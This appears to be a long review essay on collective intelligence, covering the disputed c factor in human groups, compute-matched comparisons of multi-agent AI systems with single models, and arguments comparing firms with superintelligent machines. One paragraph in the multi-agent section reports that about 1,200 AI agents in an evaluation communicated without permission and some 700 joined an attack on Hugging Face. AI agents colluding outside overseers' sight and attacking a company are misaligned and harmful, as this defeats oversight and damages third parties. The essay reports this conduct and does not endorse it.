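Groups can benefit from their members' intelligence without meeting or communicating. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kosinski and others collected people's answers to a test of visual patterns, put the people into random sets, and took the most common answer to each question in each set. The individuals had an average IQ of 122 on the test, and sets of 12 reached the equivalent of 145.

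The weak correlations in the 2010 studies count against this explanation, but *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) found strong support for it in three studies of 312 people in 106 small groups. Bates and Gupta also found a general factor, but members' IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Groups with more women or more equal turn-taking did not do reliably better. Scores on the eyes test were related to IQ. In a model combining two of the studies, those scores made a modest difference to only one group task.

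Accounting for 80 per cent of the differences corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9, compared with 0.15 in the 2010 studies. Imprecise tests weaken measured correlations, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even if half the variation in each measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.9 would still appear as about 0.45. The choice of tasks is a more likely reason. Bates and Gupta's groups worked on problems that psychologists already use to test individuals, such as filling in missing letters and completing patterns, whereas Woolley's groups also typed, planned and discussed moral questions.

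Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) also found a single factor in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a study of 105 pairs of Australian students that used three tests with definite right answers. This factor correlated at 0.65 with the members' average intelligence. Social sensitivity also predicted it, even though the researchers had replaced the eyes test with another one, partly because scores on the eyes test depend on vocabulary. Equal turn-taking did not predict it. Pairs who did much better together than alone had more uneven turns than low-scoring pairs, perhaps because the more knowledgeable member took the lead.

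Part of the 0.65 correlation may reflect skill at one pattern test, because individuals took half of it and pairs took the other half. The researchers also dropped a geography quiz because it was barely related to the other tests. The quiz was unreliable, but leaving out a task that doesn't fit makes the remaining factor look more general.

Blanchard and colleagues compared pairs with their average member rather than their better one. On a test of trick arithmetic questions, individuals got 48 per cent right and pairs got 70 per cent. If all the questions were equally hard, the nominal-group formula would predict that at least one of two people working separately would be right on 73 per cent of them. The figure would be somewhat lower if some questions were harder than others. The pairs could therefore have scored 70 per cent just by recognising the right answer when either member had it.

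### Objections to the statistics

*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017), the most thorough statistical criticism, reanalysed six samples from four earlier studies. It argues that a single factor could not explain much of the variation across a wide range of work, because some tasks had low or even negative correlations with others. It also used simulations to show that members' individual effort and ability could produce most of the correlation between group tasks. For example, a group that happens to have three hard-working members will probably do better at typing, puzzles and planning. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé argues that leadership, communication and decision-making skills all affect a team's success, and that no single factor can replace them.

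Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the links between *c* and individual tasks, and that the data did not support the claim that members' effort and ability had inflated the correlations. They agreed that researchers needed better measures and a better understanding of what causes *c* and where it stops applying.

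Rowe and colleagues' calculations partly support this reply. Using a stricter method that counts only the variation that tasks share, they found that *c* explained about 30 per cent of the variance across eight samples, below the 50 per cent minimum that some statisticians recommend. But when 85 students took an ordinary intelligence test, *g* also explained only 30 per cent, so applying that minimum would rule out *g* as well as *c*.

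The objection about effort and ability is harder to dismiss, but how much it matters depends on how *c* is used. A manager choosing a team for a project may not care whether the team's record reflects hard-working members or the way they cooperate. But someone who claims that the group has an ability of its own first has to rule out the members' hard work as the explanation.

### What the combined studies show

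In 2021 Rowe and colleagues combined 14 studies with 19 separate samples and 1,359 groups. Some of the studies also measured groups' performance on a task not used to calculate *c*. The table shows how well *c* and members' average IQ predicted this performance, along with the average from three earlier meta-analyses of IQ and group performance.

| Predictor | Correlation with group performance | 95% confidence interval | Basis |
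|---|---|---|---|
| *c* factor | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 8 samples, 857 groups |
| Average IQ, in research on *c* | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 | 5 samples, 366 groups |
| Average IQ, in earlier research | 0.28 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 3 meta-analyses |

The first two rows suggest that *c* is a better predictor than IQ. But the third row indicates that IQ predicted group performance in earlier research about as well as *c* did in the studies that measured it. The comparison is indirect, because the earlier research used other tasks and included groups in real workplaces. Results for *c* also varied so much between studies that 0.26 may not be a good guide to any particular case.

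About 80 per cent of the samples were too small to reliably detect correlations of this size. This weakens the evidence on both sides, since a small study can miss a real effect or produce a strong correlation by chance.

The results also differed by who ran the studies. Woolley and her collaborators were responsible for 12 of the 19 samples, and all their attempts to reproduce the 2010 finding of a *c* factor succeeded. By the end of 2019, when Rowe and colleagues stopped collecting studies, every attempt by independent researchers had failed completely or in part. Bates and Gupta's studies were partial failures because they found a general factor but traced it mostly to the members' intelligence. The difference between the two sets of results may come from the tasks, the analysis or both.

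Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, reported on 85 students in 29 groups. Two factors fitted the results better than one, and they resembled the standard distinction in research on individuals between using acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems. Measures of individual and collective intelligence both correlated with marks for group assignments, at 0.40 to 0.47. However, 29 groups are very few for choosing between statistical models. This is also probably not new evidence, because the numbers of students and groups match those of an unpublished thesis that the 2021 review had already included.

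### One ability or several

The largest dataset comes from Woolley's side of the debate. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 of the team's own studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and *c* explained 44 per cent of the variance, almost the same share as in the 2010 study. How members worked together predicted *c* better than their individual skills did. Rowe and colleagues (2024) objected that the analysis covered only studies using one set of online tests, and left out published studies by others that had mostly reached different conclusions.

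In a November 2025 preprint, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley argued that collective intelligence has a more complicated structure. They found that a hierarchical model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, explained the results better than the alternatives. The advantage was clearest in established groups, whose members had had time to learn to think together. The three factors come from a theory in *Understanding Collective Intelligence*, a paper in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. The preprint covers exactly as many studies, people and groups as the 2021 analysis, so it probably reanalyzes the same data.

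The preprint moves Woolley closer to critics who had found more than one factor, but it also makes the general factor harder to test. In the usual hierarchical model, a general factor influences the three abilities, which in turn influence performance on the tasks. Suppose memory has a correlation of 0.42 with attention and 0.48 with reasoning, and attention has a correlation of 0.56 with reasoning. A general factor with loadings of 0.6 for memory, 0.7 for attention and 0.8 for reasoning reproduces all three correlations exactly, because each correlation is the product of two loadings (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, for example). A general factor could do the same for almost any three positive correlations. A model with three correlated abilities and no general factor therefore fits equally well. Support for the general factor has to come from other evidence, such as success in predicting performance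 on new tasks.

*c* may apply to some kinds of work more than others. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a review in which Graf-Drasch and colleagues found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, which have a clear route to one correct answer. Several factors were needed to explain performance on open-ended tasks such as planning and negotiating. If this is right, *c* is least reliable for much of the work that companies and governments do.

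### What would settle the dispute

Rowe and colleagues want independent researchers to reproduce *c* and show that it predicts performance better than members' intelligence alone does. They recommend comparable tests for individuals and groups, with at least nine varied tasks so that narrower abilities can appear before researchers look for a general one. Studies would also have to be larger, because reliably detecting a correlation of 0.30 takes 84 groups, and detecting one of 0.10 takes 782.

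Woolley and her colleagues set themselves a similar standard in 2010, when they asked whether *c* could predict anything beyond what members' abilities explained. The two sides therefore largely agree on what *c* has to achieve but disagree about which tasks should count. Members' intelligence will probably explain most of the results if researchers use only problems from intelligence tests, but they may find no general factor if they use only open-ended tasks. A convincing study would include both kinds of task, and the researchers would commit to the tasks and the analysis before collecting data.

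Moving people between groups would be a more direct test. If *c* mostly reflects members' ability and effort, as Bates and Gupta or Credé and Howardson would expect, people's results in earlier groups should predict how well their new groups do. If *c* is a property of the group itself, some combinations of people should consistently do better or worse than their earlier results predict, including when the same people meet again later.

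This experiment would be easier with groups of AI agents, because an experimenter can run many combinations of the same models, which don't get tired or remember earlier sessions. But if some groups used stronger models than others, a general factor would probably appear because stronger models do better on most tasks. The experimenter would have to use the same models in every group, change only how they communicate and divide the work, and check whether the same arrangements did better on many different tasks, which a high score on a single benchmark could not show.

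## Testing whether groups of AI agents outperform single models

The standard of equal effort is easier to apply in experiments with AI agents than in experiments with people. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search, and reads the result before choosing the next one. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, often copies of one model, that exchange messages while working on a task. Researchers can measure how much work a group did by counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) that its models read and wrote.

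### Four ways to organise agents

- Independent samples with a vote. A program gives one model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. The answers can differ because models choose their words partly at random. No run reads another run's work, so this is a nominal group with a vote at the end.
- Debate. Each agent answers alone, then reads the other agents' answers and may change its own. After a set number of rounds, the program takes a vote or another agent gives the final answer. The aim is a better answer, whereas debate as a method of oversight is meant to help a person judge a stronger model.
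- A lead agent that delegates. The lead agent makes a plan and gives each part of the task to a subagent. Each subagent has its own context, meaning the text it can take into account at one time. The subagents return their findings, and the lead agent combines them or assigns more work.
- An open society. People release agents onto a shared platform, where the agents post messages and reply to each other. Nobody assigns roles, and no agent has to answer.

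### Giving both sides the same computation

Eight agents do at least eight times as much work as one agent that answers once. Suppose a model gets a question right in 20 per cent of its attempts. By the nominal-group formula, the probability that at least one of eight independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 per cent. Eight agents that exchange messages would have to exceed 83 per cent before anyone could conclude that the messages helped them find the answer.

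The 83 per cent applies to a single question. It does not carry over to a whole test on which the model averages 20 per cent, because such a test may mix easy questions with impossible ones.

A single model that makes eight attempts also needs a way to choose among them. If the task is to write a program and reliable tests exist, software can test all eight attempts and keep one that passes. Without such tests, it can choose the most common answer, which helps if the wrong answers are all different. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer in 40 per cent of its attempts and the right answer less often, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to be chosen. A fair comparison therefore gives the single model the same tests or method of choosing as the group.

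Counting agents also underestimates the cost of a debate, because agents have to read each other's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for this. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, the question takes *c* tokens, each answer takes ℓ tokens, and in every round after the first each agent reads the others' latest answers. The debate then uses

*KT*(*c* + ℓ) + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)ℓ

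tokens. The first term covers the question and answer for every agent in every round, and the second covers reading the other agents' answers. With five agents, three rounds, a question of 800 tokens and answers of 200, the total is 15,000 + 8,000, or 23,000 tokens. One independent attempt uses 1,000, so researchers should compare this debate with a vote over 23 attempts instead of five.

Researchers can rarely make a group and a single model use exactly the same amount of computation, but they can still draw conclusions if they know which used more. To show that communication helped, they need the group to beat a single model that used at least as much computation. A single model that does as well as the group with no more computation is enough to show that communication did not help. For example, if a group uses four times as many tokens as a single model and wins, the extra tokens could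 explain the result, but if it loses, it did not benefit from communication on that task.

### Debate compared with a vote

AI agents can give better answers by voting straight away than by debating first. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, including one in which Choi and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time. A vote over the five agents' first answers, before they had read each other's, was right 74.7 per cent of the time. The debate was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the vote, though it used more computation.

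A multi-agent system beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons across five of the nine studies. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared the system with repeated sampling instead. Most of those 53 comparisons had been too small to rule out chance in the first place. We can't infer from these figures how often groups of agents fail in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

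A debate can make answers worse even when agents are better at correcting errors than at adopting them. Suppose a share *p* of the agents start with the right answer. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. The share with the right answer then changes by

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*,

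which is negative whenever *p* is larger than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, this threshold is 75 per cent. When 60 per cent of the agents start out right, the round corrects 12 per cent of them and misleads 6 per cent, so the share rises to 66 per cent. When 80 per cent start out right, it corrects 6 per cent and misleads 8 per cent, so the share falls to 78 per cent. The formula assumes that an agent is equally likely to switch however many others disagree with it, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

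Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a difficult multiple-choice test. After three rounds, the debate was right 56.7 per cent of the time and had used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent attempts was right 58.1 per cent of the time and used about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate's clearer drawback was that all five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer on 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent attempts, so anyone who trusted unanimous answers would have been misled almost seven times as often.

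### Identical and mixed models

Different models should make more varied mistakes than copies of one model, so they should gain more from a vote. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe an analysis by Yang and colleagues in which identical agents soon stop adding new information, while mixed groups continue to improve. Anchan and Sen also describe a finding by Maryanskyy and colleagues that variety helps only if the method for selecting the final answer is good enough, and otherwise makes the group worse.

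In an exploratory test in *PACE*, mixing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B, another small open model, lowered the correlation between the agents' errors by 0.175 but raised the accuracy of their vote by only 0.3 percentage points over 250 questions. Adding a second model can also change the voters' average ability, so less correlated errors don't necessarily produce more correct majorities. The test used only two small models, so it provides little evidence about mixing the strongest ones.

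Many practical systems combine a strong model with cheaper ones, usually to save money. To find out whether variety itself helps, researchers would have to compare a mixed group with a group of identical models that has similar average ability and uses the same amount of computation.

### The Superminds Test

In the experiments so far, a program told each agent to answer. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether collective intelligence also appears when nobody organises the agents. They studied MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post, comment and vote. The researchers added their own agents, which looked like ordinary users and posted tasks but did not steer the discussions that followed.

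The test had three tiers, and each depended on the abilities tested in the one below it. The hardest tier used 2,158 very difficult academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Li and colleagues counted how often at least one comment contained the right answer, and how often the discussion as a whole arrived at it. They compared these results with those of two models working alone, which they considered the most capable of the models commonly used by agents on the platform.

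| Questions | At least one comment right | Whole discussion right | GPT-5.2 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,158 | 0.19% | 0.14% | 7.0% | 15.7% |
| The 35 that drew comments | 11.4% | 8.6% | 14.3% | 20.0% |

The scores in the first row are low almost entirely because 98.4 per cent of the questions drew no comment. Even if the agents had answered the other 35 perfectly, the society would have scored only 1.6 per cent.

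The second row is a fairer comparison, but the percentages represent only four, three, five and seven right answers, so the differences could be due to chance. They give no sign that discussion helps, but they are also too small to show that it makes agents less accurate than a single model. The discussions as a whole answered one fewer question correctly than the individual comments did.

A language model that graded the comments rated 76.5 per cent as superficial or irrelevant and found correct reasoning in only 3.6 per cent. Li and colleagues then removed comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models as hints. Three models did better, one did the same and five did worse. Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.2's score rose from 8.6 to 14.3 per cent with the hints, but in the earlier comparison it had scored 14.3 per cent on the same 35 questions without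 them.

The second tier required only school arithmetic, but the facts needed were spread over several comments. For example, one post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, and separate comments gave the number of games per year and the points per game. Of 103 such posts, 93 drew no comment from the platform's own agents. The other ten drew 17 comments. Twelve were attempts to solve the problem, and 11 of those were correct.

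In the lowest tier, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one in the sequence. Of 50 posts, 35 drew no response. The other 15 drew 17 comments, of which six continued the sequence correctly, ten were off-topic or spam, and one had the wrong format.

Li and colleagues also found that discussions under ordinary posts rarely went beyond a single round of replies, even when the posts were popular. They concluded that the main limitation was sparse and shallow interaction, not the intelligence of individual agents. The second-tier results support this, since the agents that tried to solve the problems nearly always succeeded. But there were only 12 attempts, and the agents that chose to reply may have been unusually capable.

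The low response rate is strong evidence that a large population of capable agents does not automatically become collectively intelligent, but much weaker evidence about what agents can do together when they have a reason to cooperate. The single models were told to answer every question, while the agents on MoltBook were free to ignore the questions. The group also used almost no computation on them, so the test did not equalize computation, and in this case the difference favored the single models. Li and colleagues did not post the same questions on a social network for people, who might also have left most of them unanswered.

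In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an evaluation communicated with each other without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to independent investigators (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026; Cotra, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). This is evidence that groups of agents can coordinate without anyone asking them to.

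### A research team with a lead agent

Developers report their largest gains from systems in which a lead agent divides up the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one that answers research questions. The lead agent analyses the question, saves a plan and creates subagents, usually three to five at a time. Each subagent researches its own part of the question and reports back. The lead agent then decides whether more research is needed. When it has enough information, another agent adds the citations.

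Early versions of the system divided work poorly. They created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, and when the lead agent gave vague instructions, subagents repeated each other's searches. Anthropic's engineers had to write rules for how many agents to use for each question and make the lead agent give each subagent a clear objective and boundaries.

On Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic does not give the scores, so the rise could have been from 20 to 38 per cent or from 50 to 95 per cent. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The group succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched one by one and failed.

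The group also did more work. Going by Anthropic's averages, it used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent would. Anthropic says that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On another test, which involved finding obscure information online, token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

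The gain may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than from any interaction between the agents. But a single agent can't always make good use of four times as many tokens, because its context fills up, so separate contexts are a practical advantage even if the agents never improve on each other's ideas. To measure how much dividing the work adds, Anthropic would have to give the same total number of tokens to several agents that each attempt the whole question alone, combine their findings, and compare the result with the system's.

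Anthropic also says the system is a poor fit for most coding, which has fewer parts that agents can do at the same time.

### The same models on different tasks

If some ways of organising agents produce a general group intelligence, groups organised in those ways should do well across many kinds of task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, came close to testing this. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, using the same tools and instructions for five arrangements. These were a single agent, agents working independently, agents under a leader, agents discussing as equals, and agents with both a leader and discussion. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement.

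The table shows how the group with a leader compared with a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's average score | Relative change with a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Working at a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

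Financial analysis was close to an ideal parallel task, because one agent could study news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations. Planning in Minecraft was a serial task. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. The group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the materials, although any one agent could see both at once. All four kinds of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent at planning.

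No arrangement was best for every kind of task. Having a leader helped most in financial analysis, discussion among equals worked best on office and web tasks, and agents working independently did slightly better on command-line tasks. Averaged over all the tasks and group designs, groups did 0.3 per cent worse than single models. These results look more like *The Task Space*'s results for people than like evidence of a general ability that comes from being well organised.

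Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The table suggests that a low single-agent score is not enough for a group to help, because the leader produced a substantial gain on only one of the three tasks below that level. The statistical model behind the threshold picked the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the cases held back to test it, but explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance. The software and command-line results are less certain, since each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

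Kim and colleagues limited groups and single agents to the same total number of reasoning rounds, but the groups still used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. This weakens the financial result, since a single agent with the same number of tokens might have narrowed the gap, but not the planning result, where the groups did worse despite using more.

The independent agents did badly on most tasks, but this is not evidence against voting, because the program joined their answers together without taking a vote. The 17.2-fold error amplification that Kim and colleagues report for independent agents estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures. The groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

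### What agents lose when they pass work on

There is a general reason to expect a single agent to win when both sides have the same resources. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that agents write their messages from material that a single agent could have read in full. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full material and *M* the messages. Then

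*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* is mutual information, as in the measure of integrated information. Rewriting or summarising a text can lose information about the answer but cannot add any.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five group designs on questions that require several linked facts. They gave the single agent and each group the same number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. With 100 tokens, too few for any of the systems to reason usefully, debate was right 37.0 per cent of the time on average and the single agent 29.0 per cent. With 500 tokens, debate reached 38.0 per cent and the single agent 39.0 per cent. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

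Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's second experiment shows how much worse agents can do when information is split among them. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. The facts formed a hidden profile, in which every agent saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate but only two of the six that favoured the right one. After a debate, the group chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single copy that read all the facts was right 92.5 per cent of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens.

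As in Stasser and Titus's experiment with students, the agents often failed to share information that only one of them had seen. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6 per cent of cases. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) suggests that AI systems would contribute more to groups if they could model what others believe and want. An agent that did this well might recognise which facts the others lacked. The paper illustrates the idea with simple mathematical models, not language models, so it remains a hypothesis for agents like these. Stronger models may also share information better than the small one in this experiment.

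### Why splitting up long tasks can still help

Tran and Kiela's argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. Real models often become less accurate as the context grows, even when it contains all the information they need. Anchan and Sen use this decline to explain why some researchers find groups of agents useless and others find them indispensable. A new agent that takes over has less to read and makes fewer mistakes, but the handover may leave out something it needs.

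They illustrate this with an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time and keeps everything it has read in its context. Under their assumptions, its error rate is about 1 per cent at first, 5 per cent by the 22nd transaction and 19 per cent by the 100th. A handover fails about 2 per cent of the time. If a fresh agent takes over after every five transactions, the chances of checking the whole ledger without an error are as follows.

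| Transactions | One agent throughout | A fresh agent after every five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 91% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

Handing over a ledger of six transactions from one agent to another does slightly more harm than good, but a single agent would almost certainly fail on a ledger of 100. So a serial task can benefit from several agents if it is long enough, although they do not finish it any faster. This may partly explain why groups did so badly at planning in Minecraft, where a single agent often needed only a few steps.

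Anchan and Sen then tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured how one language model's accuracy declined as its context grew and how much a handover hurt performance, and predicted that handing over would improve results from about ten transactions. Handing over did better than using a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. But they tested no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so they did not show that a single agent does better on short ones. The test also covered only one task and one language model.

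Meyerson and colleagues, whose work Anchan and Sen summarise, provide the most extreme example of dividing a task. They had AI agents solve a version of the disc-moving puzzle that Shaw gave her students, and the agents completed more than a million steps without an error. An agent that averaged one mistake per million steps would fail at a million-step task about 63 per cent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues gave each step to several agents, which saw only what they needed for that step, and the program accepted the first answer to get a set number of votes ahead. Splitting the task kept the error rate from rising, and voting removed most of the remaining errors.

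The group did complete a task that no single agent comes close to completing, but people had worked out how to divide the puzzle, and each step was simple. Anchan and Sen report a similar result from Jwalapuram and colleagues, in which a division of work designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task that required a lot of reading. Six systems that organised agents automatically failed on that task, and on almost every other task they did worse than a simple vote over repeated attempts. So the experts deserve part of the credit for the higher score.

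Gains of this kind may not require more than one agent. Sun and colleagues, also in Anchan and Sen's review, enabled a single agent to work on longer tasks by removing finished work from its context. The agent must keep a summary of what it removes, so it can lose information as a group does in a handover.

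## Judging the comparison between organisations and superintelligent machines

Unlike most groups in these experiments, firms and states work for years on many kinds of task. People who compare organisations with superintelligent machines usually argue that superhuman agents with their own goals already exist, and that advanced AI will resemble them. They reason that an organisation achieves things no individual could, and pursues goals of its own, such as profit or territory, which its members may not share.

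### Reassurance and warning

Some people find this comparison comforting. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding discusses the technology writer Ramez Naam's description of the chipmaker Intel as an existing self-improving "superintelligence". Vinding points out that computer programs already make calculations no human could, and that engineers in almost every field need these programs to design new tools. This has led to continued growth but hardly to an abrupt explosion of intelligence.

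Muehlhauser objected that organisations are rarely the best at composing music or proving theorems, and that their members' brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* replies that musical skill matters only to organisations whose goals require it, and that many organisations have warehouses of computers, can buy more, and can pay for AI research. Despite its title, it concludes that if superhuman agents that enhance themselves are dangerous when their motives are unlike ours, we should worry about organisations too.

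Charles Stross, who likened corporations to slow-motion paperclip maximisers, makes this warning his main point. A commenter on the AI Impacts article extends the comparison to states, describing them as large computers regulated by laws. The commenter adds that a constitution is supposed to keep a state friendly but often fails.

The essay's reply to Muehlhauser makes it too easy for an agent to count as intelligent. If the only skills that matter are those an agent's goals require, a chess program that aims only to win at chess is as broadly intelligent as it needs to be. Both the reassurance and the warning also depend on the assumption that machines would be superhuman in the same ways as organisations.

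### Chollet's argument about civilisation

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more ambitious version of the argument in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his observation that billions of human brains have come and gone without any of them designing an intelligence greater than itself. Chollet concluded that one person cannot do this in a lifetime, but that civilisation might, because it accumulates knowledge over thousands of years and stores most of its intelligence outside brains, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions such as science. He expected a superhuman AI to be one more contributor to civilisation, no more able than any of us to build its own successor alone.

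Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main objection is that we can learn little about the limits of other minds from the limits of human brains. The cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but that was no reason to think humans couldn't. He also argues that a single system could get much further than civilisation has. The program AlphaGo Zero played the board game Go against itself for three days and surpassed the knowledge that human players had built up over many generations.

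Chollet could reply that Go is unusually easy to practise. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games inside a computer and learn at once who had won each, whereas a new drug or aircraft has to be tested in the world. He could also reply that a company built the program using computers and mathematics that civilisation had supplied. This is true, but it is a weaker reply because it concerns where the program came from rather than how well it could play.

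Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much time research spends waiting. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. If thinking speeds up by a factor of *k*, and a share *f* of the original time goes on things that faster thinking cannot shorten, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*).

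With *k* = 1,000, a factor of 50 means *f* is about 2 per cent. If *f* were 20 per cent, progress would be only about five times faster. Yudkowsky expects fast thinkers to wait less by choosing smaller experiments, while Chollet expects bottlenecks to appear elsewhere. Neither measured *f*, so the argument about civilisation does not show that a machine could never progress faster than civilisation does.

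### What firms do better than their members

In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts that a firm is far better than any individual at tasks that many people can work on in parallel, such as designing an airliner.

On other tasks, he expects a firm to do about as well as its best member, and sometimes worse. His example is a company the size of Microsoft that had to play Go in 2010. It could find its strongest player, but it probably couldn't play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion.

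A calculation shows why adding more proposals to choose from helps less and less. Suppose the quality of people's strategies is distributed like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the firm always recognises the best one.

| People who each propose a strategy | Average quality of the best proposal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
| 1,000,000 | 173 |

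Going from ten people to a million improves the best proposal by 50 points, but somebody in the firm could still make that proposal alone. The firm also has to recognise that the proposal is the best one. When AlphaGo, an earlier version of the Go program, played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a commentator mistook one of its best moves for an error. If an employee of the Go-playing firm had suggested that move, the others would probably have rejected it.

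Yudkowsky's rule is too strict, because groups can sometimes beat the best individual on a single puzzle, as Laughlin's code-breaking groups did. But Laughlin's groups of five did no better than his groups of three, so the result gives no reason to expect a thousand employees to play Go far above the level of the strongest player among them.

Adding people doesn't speed up work that must be done in sequence. A thousand accountants can audit a thousand branches in the time one accountant needs for one branch, but they can't finish a calculation any sooner than one accountant could if each step needs the result of the step before. So a firm can do an enormous amount of work in a week and still take months to respond to something new, which is partly why governments can keep up with it.

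Yudkowsky also argues that firms can hire, train and reorganise people but cannot give them better brains. He thinks attempts to improve how a firm thinks often end in more bureaucracy. An AI, by contrast, might be able to rewrite its own algorithms. This difference applies best to firms that rely on human thinking. A firm that hands more of its work to AI can replace or retrain the systems doing it, but it also becomes a weaker precedent for living with AI, because it is itself becoming the kind of AI system we are trying to predict.

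Firms share some of the abilities that make people worry about AI. Arbital lists general intelligence, an understanding of the wider world, and models of human psychology good enough to deceive people. But outsiders can usually understand a firm's strategy once they learn of it, unless the firm's researchers know something that nobody else does. MIRI describes showing someone in 1517 the design for an air conditioner. That person could study every part and still not see that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. A machine that understood the world much better than we do might have many plans that we could not understand even after studying them.

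### Epistemic and instrumental efficiency

Yudkowsky also compares firms with two standards that he thinks a superintelligence would meet. One is epistemic efficiency. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot find a predictable error in its estimates. The estimates can still be wrong, but you can't predict in which direction. Share prices come close to this. Most of us would dismiss a claim to have a secret method for using public information to predict 10 per cent changes in the share prices of America's largest companies, even though those prices do sometimes change that much.

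An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot find a better way to achieve its goals than the one it has chosen. A comment under the AI Impacts article illustrates this with a modern chess program playing a grandmaster. If the program makes a move the grandmaster did not expect, she should conclude that the move is strong or that the one she expected was weak. The program may make mistakes, but she could not recognise them.

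According to Yudkowsky, firms meet neither standard. The market's estimate of a firm's value may be efficient, but the firm's own forecasts are not. A firm could improve them with an internal prediction market, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if, say, a product ships on time. The price of a contract then serves as a forecast. Very few firms do this, and Yudkowsky suspects the reason is that the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

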